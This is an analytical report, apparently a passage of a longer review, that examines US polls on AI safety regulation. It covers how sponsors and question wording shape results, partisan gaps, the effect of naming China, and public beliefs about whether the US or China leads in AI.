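Different advocacy groups may share a point of view and also poll the same panel of respondents. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its poll *AI Principles* (2026) describes its sample in almost the same words as the AI Policy Institute uses. It is safer not to count such polls as independent confirmation of each other.

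Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an earlier AI Policy Institute survey, from January 2025, in which 73% preferred safety mandates and 7% preferred no regulation. Support for mandates rose to 78% in the 2026 poll, but the 2025 mandates included approval by a government board before release and the 2026 version did not, so the rise may reflect a milder policy. The share preferring a ban to no regulation rose more, from 48% to 63%. A constant bias in the institute's polls could not have caused that rise, though a change in wording could have.

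### TechNet's polls on a single national policy

TechNet, a network of technology executives, commissioned two online polls on AI law from the firm Morning Consult. The *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) covered 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4, and the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) covered 1,978 from November 22 to 24.

On the main question, voters chose which of two arrangements they preferred, "even if neither is exactly right." In both polls, 71% chose a single national development policy for AI, and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies."

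The wording favors the national policy, which sounds orderly and has no stated drawback, while the alternative makes people imagine 50 conflicting sets of rules. Respondents also couldn't choose a federal minimum that states could add to. They couldn't say they were unsure either, although as many as 25% did on other questions in the same polls. If 20% of each side had chosen "not sure," the result would have been about 57% to 23%.

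In November, voters then answered 12 more questions before Morning Consult repeated the main one. The first mentioned that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, and asked how concerned voters were that "this fragmented system" would make it harder to beat adversaries like China. About two-thirds (67%) were concerned, but only 26% were very concerned. Other statements linked state laws to lost competitiveness, weaker national security and trouble for small companies. One question mentioned the view that states should lead because federal regulation was too slow, but it asked only how concerned voters were about startups, so they had no way to say they agreed with that view.

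After all this, support for a single national policy rose from 71% to 75%. In June it had risen from 71% to 76% after nine similar questions. Before rounding, both increases were about 4 points. That is a small effect for so many one-sided questions, perhaps because most people who could be persuaded already supported the policy when first asked.

TechNet put the second result in the headline of its press release, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy*, and did the same with the 75% in November. The June poll's summary explained that the 76% came after voters had learned about AI laws, but the November summary gave the 75% simply as what voters wanted.

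The November release changed the meaning of another result. According to TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. The statement shown to voters said these authorities might be unable to spot security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards." Many people who would let California regulate AI would agree that it shouldn't set national security standards.

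More importantly for the debate about safety rules, neither TechNet poll asked whether voters wanted AI companies to face safety requirements, or whether they would accept slower development to get them. A single national policy could be strict or almost empty, so it could appeal both to people who want Congress to require safety tests and to people who want Congress only to block state laws. The China questions concerned the disadvantages of having many different laws, not of having strict ones.

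The polls contain some evidence of support for national rules. In November, 69% agreed that a single standard was important so that companies had clear rules and the country stayed competitive. People's tendency to agree with poll statements and the mention of competitiveness probably raised that figure, but the statement implies that rules and competitiveness are compatible, which is close to what supporters of safety laws argue.

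Published polls may also leave out some of what the industry knows about public opinion. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI, an offshoot of the Leading the Future super PAC, plans to run issue ads for federal rather than state regulation. Groups that spend millions on ads usually test their messages first, and they have little reason to publish unfavorable results.

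### Opposite results on preemption in the same week

The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on November 24 and 25, starting as TechNet's November poll ended (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Of those voters, 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not add to, and 13% were unsure.

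The same electorate could produce both results, though they seem to conflict. If voters were divided exactly as Demand Progress found, reaching TechNet's 71% would take the 34% who wanted only a national standard plus another 37% of voters, a little over half of everyone else. Many people who want a federal minimum plus state laws would probably choose a national policy if the only alternative was 50 separate ones.

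Demand Progress also designed its poll in ways that helped its case. It first asked whether people trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence, and then asked about a bill to prevent states from passing their own AI laws. Voters favored letting states pass such laws by 52% to 35%. The question did not mention the cost of complying with different state laws or competition with China.

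Later questions described the bill as a Republican plan to add preemption to the annual defense bill. One included the Republican argument that AI progress was essential to national security. In response, 48% still thought preemption should not be in the defense bill, while 30% did not want to block a policy that could increase innovation. By then only 1,842 people were answering, and 1,468 answered the final question, 35% fewer than at the start. If people gave up because the questions bored or annoyed them, those who remained may not have been typical.

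The group's sample was evenly divided on regulating business in general, with 45% worried more that the government would regulate too much and 44% that it would not regulate enough. Asked about AI, 68% worried that the government would not regulate enough and 21% that it would regulate too much. An excess of people who like all regulation therefore can't explain the sample's support for AI rules.

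The legislative procedure named in a poll question can also affect the answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% opposed using military spending legislation to block state AI rules and 19% supported it. Some opponents may have objected mainly to putting the policy in a defense bill.

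The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey offered a middle position. It found that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let states regulate until Congress passed a federal law. The institute added the last two figures and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. But "until" suggests that state authority would end when Congress acted. An industry group could just as reasonably add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would accept national rules in place of state ones, close to TechNet's 71%.

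### Sponsors with other interests

Morning Consult, which also polled for TechNet, conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for the Tech Oversight Project less than a month after TechNet's second survey. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters about AI's possible harms. Sixty-nine percent agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63% agreed that it would expose young people to harmful content. In TechNet's November poll, 55% were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their own lives. The results differ because the clients wanted to know different things, and a person could easily hold all three views.

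The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, has a direct economic interest in AI policy because its members' work and jobs are at risk. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a poll the campaign commissioned, more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology.

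That comparison ranks the popularity of separate ideas. It doesn't show that people would give up the lead to get the guardrails, since many may want both, as Gallup found in 2025. The coalition called AI "a vote-moving issue," but the popularity of an idea doesn't show that it influences how people vote.

### Whether sponsors created the majority for rules

If support for safety rules depended mainly on who paid for the poll, safety advocates' polls should show much more of it than other polls do on similar questions. The table compares the most similar questions, but the policies they cover still differ, so small differences in support mean little.

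| Type of question | Poll | Kind of sponsor | Result | Safety share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care or speed | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety advocate | 69%–19% | 78% |
| Care or speed | Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | Public affairs firm | 68%–25% | 73% |
| Care or speed | Fox News, December 2025 | Media | 80%–19% | 81% |
| Rules or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety advocate | 78%–8% | 91% |
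| Rules or no regulation | Searchlight Institute | Democratic-leaning think tank | 67%–15% | 82% |
| China as a drawback | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety advocate | 55%–26% | 68% |
| China as a drawback | Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Media | 43%–33% | 57% |

Narrative Strategies (2026) surveyed 1,033 registered voters online from June 19 to 22, about a week after the AI Policy Institute's survey. It asked whether the United States needed to move quickly on AI to "lead the world and secure its benefits" or carefully to "understand and manage its risks." Both options sound attractive, and neither mentions a drawback. Unlike the institute's respondents, these voters had answered only general questions about AI before this question, and 55% had a favorable view of it. Still, the share who preferred caution was within a point of the share who chose safety review in the institute's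 survey.

Academic polls have produced similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% thought it had done too much and 26% about the right amount. The 65% is close to the 68% in the Demand Progress poll who worried more about too little AI regulation. In the Program for Public Consultation survey, 79% favored tests for AI programs after reading five arguments against them, which is higher than any of the AI Policy Institute's results for safety testing.

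Sponsorship may still raise the support that a poll finds. When the alternative was no regulation, the share favoring rules was 9 points higher in the AI Policy Institute's polling than in the Searchlight Institute's, perhaps because the AI Policy Institute mentioned bioweapons and Searchlight mentioned slower research than in other countries. But a bias of about 10 points could not turn a minority into majorities this large.

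Support for AI safety rules is weaker when a question presents China's progress as a drawback of regulation, and for such questions the wording seems to matter more than the sponsor. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of the companies developing AI or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" in the technology. Limited regulation was the bigger worry for 43%, and strict regulation for 33%.

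Napolitan News Service also reports that 23% were not sure, a much larger share than in most of the other polls. The question required people to compare two dangers, and many may not have known how likely either was. Like Change Research's 2025 question, it described the rules as strict and offered a moderate alternative, which should have reduced support for them. Limited regulation was still the most common choice for the greater danger, including among Republicans (48%). But it fell short of a majority, so this poll and the AI Policy Institute's survey are not enough to show that most Americans would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for strict rules.

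## How Republicans and Democrats differ

Most Republicans and most Democrats want rules for AI, but the partisan gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points, partly because pollsters have measured three different things. Some questions ask about rules without mentioning a rival, some ask about rules while naming China, and others ask how much people care whether the United States is ahead. Someone can care a great deal about being ahead and still want strict rules, so a wide partisan gap on that question need not produce a wide gap on rules.

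### Pace and priorities in the AP-NORC poll

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast in the United States. Among all adults, 64% said too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted the survey from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a probability sample of 2,140 adults.

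That 22-point gap is too large to be chance. The poll's margin of error of 2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.9. With that design effect, the margin of error on the gap would be about 8 points even if the sample had only 600 people from each party.

People who think AI is moving too fast may still not want regulators involved if they distrust the government. It is also possible to want rules without minding the pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico who had "all the normal concerns" about AI but said "the speed doesn't really bother me."

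Poll respondents also rated how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. Among all adults, about eight in ten rated human control and protecting workers as extremely or very important. About half gave innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give high importance to limiting environmental harm, while Republicans were more likely to give it to economic growth and competing with countries such as China.

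The parties seem to differ more over economic growth and rivalry with other countries than over the technology itself, since they agreed on innovation. Republicans should have rated innovation higher than Democrats did if they simply valued technological progress more. But respondents rated each goal separately, so their answers can't show which goal they would give up.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) has the clearest figures on how far the parties differ over leading in AI. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 32% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats called it somewhat important, so large majorities of both parties attached at least some importance to leading and differed mostly in how much. Change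 Research found a similar gap in March 2025 when it asked about preserving the lead over China.

### Judging the government and choosing a policy

The widest partisan gap on AI rules in general comes from a survey of 1,330 adult citizens run from February 17 to March 20, 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The overall figure was 65%.

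The gap between the parties is 24 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The Republican majority, at 53%, is less certain. The survey included 519 Republicans, and after accounting for its design effect, the margin of error for that figure is between 5 and 6 points, so the true share could be slightly below half.

The other answers show what the remaining Republicans thought:

| The government has done | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
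|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| About the right amount | 14% | 18% | 39% |
| Too much | 9% | 10% | 7% |

Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to say the government had regulated AI too much. Nearly all of the gap between the parties comes from Republicans who were satisfied with the current amount of regulation.

Republicans' satisfaction may have had as much to do with the government as with AI. Respondents were judging what the government had done while a Republican president was in office. Republicans who wanted safety tests might still have hesitated to say the government was failing, and Democrats with no strong views on AI might have been glad to say so.

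Different outlooks on AI explain little of the gap. Democrats were more pessimistic, with 47% expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 35% of Republicans. People who expected a very negative impact were also much more likely to say the government had done too little (83%) than people who expected a very positive one (43%). But if Democrats and Republicans with the same outlook had given the same answers, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of about 24. This estimate multiplies the share of each party that held each outlook, from Annenberg's topline, by the share of all people with that outlook who said "too little."

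The gap between Republicans and Democrats is smaller on questions about what people want. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. More regulation was favored by 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 9 points when Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and faster development, and 6 points when Fox News asked in May 2026 whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first.

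The answer choices may explain part of this pattern. Gallup and Fox offered options that few people in either party liked, so the parties could not differ much. Navigator's question, like Annenberg's, let people compare what they wanted with the current situation, so their opinions of the current government could affect their answers.

In Annenberg's survey, 72% of independents wanted more done, nearly the same share as Democrats, but in Navigator's only 56% wanted more regulation, a smaller share than among Republicans. Annenberg counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, so its sample included only 115 independents, and the margin of error for them is more than 10 points. Neither figure is a good basis for claims about what independents think.

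### Whether naming China widens the gap

Since Republicans care more about leading in AI, naming China should reduce their support for rules more than it reduces Democrats' support. In the most direct test, a 2024 survey, America's New Majority Project asked people about limits on AI before and after raising China. Support for limits fell by only 2 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. If the sample had been random, the margin of error on that difference would be 4 to 6 points, depending on how many people changed their minds in each direction. Naming China might therefore have widened the gap between the parties by a few points, but probably not by 10.

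The same survey suggests that the effect was so small because most people who worried about China did not abandon limits over it. Among Republicans, 47% had called Chinese leadership a greater risk than rapid American development, and support for limits fell by 16 points, about a third of that share. Among Democrats, 37% had called China the greater risk, and support fell by 14 points, a little over a third.

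That ratio gives a rough estimate for 2026. If one in three of the people who told Pew that leading was extremely or very important stopped supporting rules at the prospect of losing the lead, Republican support would fall by 18 points and Democratic support by about 11. A 20-point gap on the value of leading would widen the gap on rules by only 7 points. Fox's 6-point gap, for example, would become about 13. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because Pew asked about leadership in general rather than the threat from China.

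One later poll found no sign of even this much widening. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats saw limited regulation as a bigger risk than strict rules that might give China the lead. This reverses the usual order of the parties, but a 6-point difference in a survey of 1,000 voters could easily be chance. An Annenberg survey conducted the same month found Democrats 24 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little.

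Napolitan's question differed from Annenberg's in more than its mention of China. Napolitan asked about letting companies develop AI with little regulation, which may bother Republicans who distrust large technology companies, and did not ask respondents to judge the government. The mention of China might still have moved some Republicans toward lighter regulation, and the rest of the wording might have had the opposite effect on others.

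The table groups published party figures by what the question measured.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Higher among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules in general** | | | | |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Prefer limits, before China questions | 64% | 66% | Republicans, by 2 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if slower | 88% | 79% | Democrats, by 9 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | Democrats, by 24 |
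| Fox News, May 2026 | Public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | Democrats, by 6 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | Democrats, by 13 |
| **Rules, with China named** | | | | |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Prefer limits, after China questions | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | 42% | 48% | Republicans, by 6 |
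| **Value of leading** | | | | |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Chinese leadership is the greater risk | 37% | 47% | Republicans, by 10 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Worthwhile to try to preserve the lead | 53% | 80% | Republicans, by 27 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Leading is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | Republicans, by 20 |

Two other polls from 2026 suggest that Republicans, or at least Trump's voters, do respond differently when the country's lead is at risk. In one, Change Research's April survey, Swartz saw a clear partisan difference over strict rules that might make the country lose its lead. Without percentages, that difference can't be compared with the gaps in the table.

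The other is a Politico Poll from September 2026, which *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes for the website Political Wire. In the poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many respondents, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized keeping the lead over other countries, including China. This split shows much weaker support for slowing down than the majorities in most other polls.

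Goddard's headline goes further than his summary. Trump's voters may care more about the lead over China, but that doesn't show that fear of China caused the division. Showing that would require knowing how far apart Trump's voters and everyone else were when the question didn't mention China. Trump's voters also include many independents, so they are not quite the same group as Republicans.

A randomized test of the wording could settle whether mentioning China widens the partisan gap, but it would need a large sample. It compares four groups (Democrats and Republicans, each with and without the mention of China), and the sampling errors of all four add to the uncertainty. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point widening, with answers near 50%, requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.10², or 784 people per group, which is more than 3,100 in total before any allowance for weighting. Most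 AI polls interview 1,000 to 2,000 people, so even a pollster who randomized the wording would usually miss an effect of the size the 2024 survey suggests.

### Divisions among Republicans

Republicans who do not want more regulation include those who think the government has done about the right amount and those who think it has done too much. In Annenberg's survey, the first group outnumbered the second by more than five to one.

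In a May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of advanced AI systems, 17% preferred that companies test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The sample excluded independents who lean Republican, so the results describe only people who identify with the party.

The sponsor campaigns for AI safeguards, and its wording probably raised the 71%. The poll's first question asked how concerned people were that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, and 83% were at least somewhat concerned. "Independent security testing" would appeal to anyone who had just thought about that danger. The 12% who wanted no standards are probably a more stable group, since they held their position despite the introduction. Their share is also similar to the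 7% of Republicans in Annenberg's survey who thought the government had done too much.

Another question in the poll offered two strict options and "neither". Half of the Republicans preferred a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% preferred a rule that the government must approve AI systems as safe before release, and 9% chose neither. The two strict options overlap so much that the choice between them means little. In the earlier question, 29% had chosen voluntary testing or no standards, so the 91% who picked a strict option here must include people who would have preferred something lighter.

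Views differ by ideology in the same way they differ by party. Balara reports that conservatives in Fox's December 2025 poll leaned more toward speed than liberals did, but that even among conservatives, only a minority put the race with China first.

### Cues from party leaders

People often take cues from politicians they trust, especially on unfamiliar subjects. If this explains the partisan gap, the gap should grow when party leaders take opposing positions, and Republicans should become less worried about AI once Trump promotes it.

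According to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), since 2021 Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the parties were nearly level, at 50% and 51%. In Navigator's October 2026 poll, 46% of Democrats were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 34% of Republicans. The two polls' questions differ, but Democrats now seem to be more worried about AI than Republicans.

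Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies have also diverged. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two groups gave AI companies roughly equal ratings in the 2024 Axios Harris rankings, and that over the next two years Republicans' views improved while Democrats' became much less favorable. Fox found that the share of voters who were extremely or very concerned about AI rose by 7 points between May 2023 and December 2025. It rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, which implies a much smaller rise among Republicans. Fox asked only half of its sample the question in 2023, so the figures for each party are imprecise.

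These differences could arise even if voters had never heard an argument about China. Republicans may worry less because they trust the president, and Democrats may worry more because they don't. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is far wider than the 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little, so naming the leaders brought out party loyalties more than the policy question did.

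Still, the partisan gap was narrower on AI than on the other seven issues in that survey. On AI, 24% of the public thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, the highest share for any issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that AI may be too new for the parties to have established clear positions.

Republican leaders have sent mixed signals. Because of China, Trump has resisted slowing AI development, but in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 89% of Republicans agreed with a statement that attributed support for some safeguards to him. The poll also quoted two members of his circle and asked whose view was closer to the respondent's own. Twelve percent chose the former AI adviser David Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook," and 71% chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to make sure that "things stay safe." The result is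 weak evidence about either man's influence, because a promise of safety was always likely to beat a slangy call to leave companies alone.

Republican support for testing in that poll did not seem to depend on Trump's name. When a question said that Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI for national security risks, 77% of Republicans were in favor. When a question did not mention him, 85% favored mandatory audits by independent third parties. The comparison can't measure his effect, because the policies differ and all respondents had read about Trump before the audit question. But it gives no sign that Republicans accept AI rules only when he endorses them.

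Leaders may also have limited influence because many voters don't trust their own party on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Leaders seem more likely to have a strong effect on judgments about how the government is doing, where the partisan gap is widest, than on support for safety rules. Most Republicans still support such rules despite Trump's opposition to strict regulation.

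### Prior views of China

Republicans may instead have already been more worried about China, and that worry may have shaped how they responded to the argument for racing ahead. The 2024 survey supports this, because Republicans were already 10 points more likely than Democrats to call Chinese leadership the greater risk while Joe Biden was president. Pew Research Center notes that Biden emphasized keeping AI technology away from adversaries such as China, so Democrats had also heard a warning about China from their own leader.

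Prior views are hard to separate completely from cues from politicians. Republicans' views of China in 2024 may have come partly from years of speeches by Republican politicians, including Trump in his first term. Researchers can't use a poll taken at one moment to distinguish opinions shaped by earlier cues from those formed independently.

People who are equally worried about China can also want opposite policies, because they may fear different things. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect relations between the United States and China over the next ten years, 48% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact, and about three in ten in each party were unsure. Annenberg didn't ask what kind of damage people had in mind. Someone who fears an arms race or an accident has a reason to want rules and negotiations, while fear of losing to China is a reason to want faster AI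 development.

Views of China therefore probably explain much of the gap on the value of leading, but they don't explain the gap on rules in general well. In May 2024, Republicans already worried more than Democrats about a Chinese lead, yet they supported limits on AI as much as Democrats did. If older views of China caused the later gap, something must have made them more relevant to AI rules. The most obvious candidate is a president who repeatedly presented AI as a race.

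## Who Americans think is ahead in AI, and whether they care

Few Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI, though opponents of strict AI rules warn that it could lose its lead. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% said the two were about equally advanced, and 33% were not sure.

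Pew surveyed a probability sample of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. The margin of error is about 2.3 points even assuming a large design effect, so chance can't explain China's 24-point lead.

Pew Research Center then asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). In total, 77% called it at least somewhat important, close to the 79% who told Gallup in 2025 that a more advanced American AI was important.

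| Group | U.S. ahead | Equal | China ahead | Not sure | Leading extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% | 50% | 31% | 18% |
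| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | – | – | – | – | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | – | – | – | – | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | – | – | – | – | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65+ | – | – | – | – | 56% | 30% | 11% |

The party rows include people who lean toward a party. Pew published results by age only for the question about importance.

In every group with published figures, more people put China ahead in AI than the United States. That includes Republicans, although President Trump told an audience in Washington "We're leading China" on the day Pew released the results, according to Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

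Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to say the United States is ahead in AI (16% to 9%) and less likely to be unsure (28% to 38%). The same share of both groups, 36%, said China is ahead.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* questionnaire (2026) lists "not sure" among the answers to the first question but not the second. Some people who called leadership "somewhat important" may therefore have had no real opinion. Respondents also answered the second question just after comparing the United States with China, which may have made leading seem more important.

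### A poll with the opposite result

In a poll published the week before Pew's fieldwork, the London consultancy Public First surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that 51% of the Americans surveyed put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead. Futurism reports that the other 25% answered "don't know."

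Those three figures add up to 100%, so Public First evidently did not offer "equally advanced" as an answer. That explains only part of the difference. Even if all 18% who chose "equally advanced" in Pew's survey had picked the United States, along with enough unsure respondents to bring the unsure share down to 25%, the United States would have had 38%, 13 points short of Public First's result. The rest must come from the wording or the samples. Chen describes the comparison as one of "AI capability and innovation," and "innovation" may make people think of Silicon Valley. It is less likely that the gap arose because Public First's sample had too many AI enthusiasts, since even chatbot users in Pew's survey rarely put the United States ahead.

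Pew's result is closer to Gallup's from 2025, when 12% thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI. It also fits a wider belief in China's rise. In a poll for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought China's overall power equaled or exceeded their own country's. People who know little about AI may have based their answers to Pew on that general impression. The contrast with Public First suggests that many of them hold the belief loosely and could answer differently if asked a different question.

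### Where the two countries' models stood

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests leading models from both countries. It estimates each model's ability from the tasks the model solves, giving more credit for harder ones. On its scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 50% chance of success would rise to about 91%. CAISI can then measure China's lag as the time between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the earlier American model with the same ability.

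Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 six days before Pew's survey began. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The Chinese model lagged by about six months overall and about four months in cybersecurity. In April, CAISI had found a lag of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

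The American government has a stake in such comparisons, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. The research group Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to December 2025, American developers made every model at the frontier and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap was always between four and 14 months.

The comparison became less clear a few weeks after Pew's survey, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. But it did much worse than the leading American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company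 network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage of performance instead of in months, but their figures don't form a single trend. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

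The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on the test, because all good models get nearly full marks on easy ones. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored about 1% lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on problems based on a high school mathematics tournament (97.8% against 98.7%). On rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 47% lower (41.7% against 78.0%).

At the end of November, the gap was expected to widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Chinese developers faced export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

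If "more advanced" means having the most capable models overall, the 12% were right in June and the 36% were wrong. But Pew did not define the phrase, and model tests leave out much of what it could mean, including chips, investment, robots and how widely people use AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the AI Index found the United States ahead in capital, infrastructure and chips, and China ahead in patents, publications and robotics. Someone thinking of robotics could reasonably put China ahead without believing that it has the most capable models.

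### Nothing to lose, or a need to catch up

These beliefs affect how people hear a trade-off question. In April, Change Research asked voters whether they want strict rules even if America gives up its lead, which implies that America has one. In Pew's survey, 54% of adults thought that China was ahead or that the two countries were level, so they saw no American lead to give up.

Believing that either country is ahead in AI could lead someone to support safety rules or oppose them. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might conclude that safety rules would do little further harm to the US position, or that the United States has to catch up without delay. Someone who thinks the United States is ahead might conclude that it has time for safety tests, or that the tests would put its lead at risk.

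No pollster appears to have tested these possibilities by publishing support for AI rules separately for people who think China is ahead, people who think the United States is ahead and people who are unsure. Pew has also not published a comparison of its own two questions, which would show whether people who think China is ahead care more or less about the United States leading.

Since 36% of adults said China is ahead and 77% called leading at least somewhat important, at least 13% (36 + 77 − 100) must have said both, and as many as 36% could have. Some people who think China is ahead therefore still consider leading important, but the totals don't show what share of them do.

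The results by group give some support to the idea that people who think China is ahead see less to lose. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead and less likely to attach great importance to leading, and they are somewhat more supportive of rules in most polls. Women differed from men in the same way on Pew's two questions and were also more likely to want limits on AI in the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project.

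This is weak evidence, because Democrats and Republicans differ in many other ways. Views of who was ahead could also explain at most 13 points of the 20-point partisan gap on the importance of leading. Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%). Suppose this view alone determined people's answers about importance, so that everyone who put China ahead said leading was unimportant and everyone else said it was important. The parties would then be only 13 points apart on importance, so something else must account for at least 7 points of the actual gap, and probably far more.

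The belief could also be a result of how people feel about the race, rather than a cause. Republicans who want the United States to dominate may be more reluctant to admit that it is behind, particularly under a Republican president, than people who never cared much about the race.

### Why leading matters to people

Pew asked how much leadership in AI matters, but none of its published questions asked why. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 1,000 people, matched to the population of registered voters, that YouGov ran from May 1 to 5, 2026, for the conservative think tank American Compass (2026). The group wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, so it had an interest in finding that voters worry about Chinese AI.

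It nonetheless gave respondents a way to reject the idea of a race. When asked how important it was to win, 32% said very important, 18% somewhat important and 10% not important, while 15% were unsure. The remaining 25% chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. That answer was more popular among Democrats than "very important," by 35% to 21%, but among Republicans "very important" won by 49% to 19%. (The group's summary says that 54% called winning at least somewhat important, but the figures in its chart add up to 50%.)

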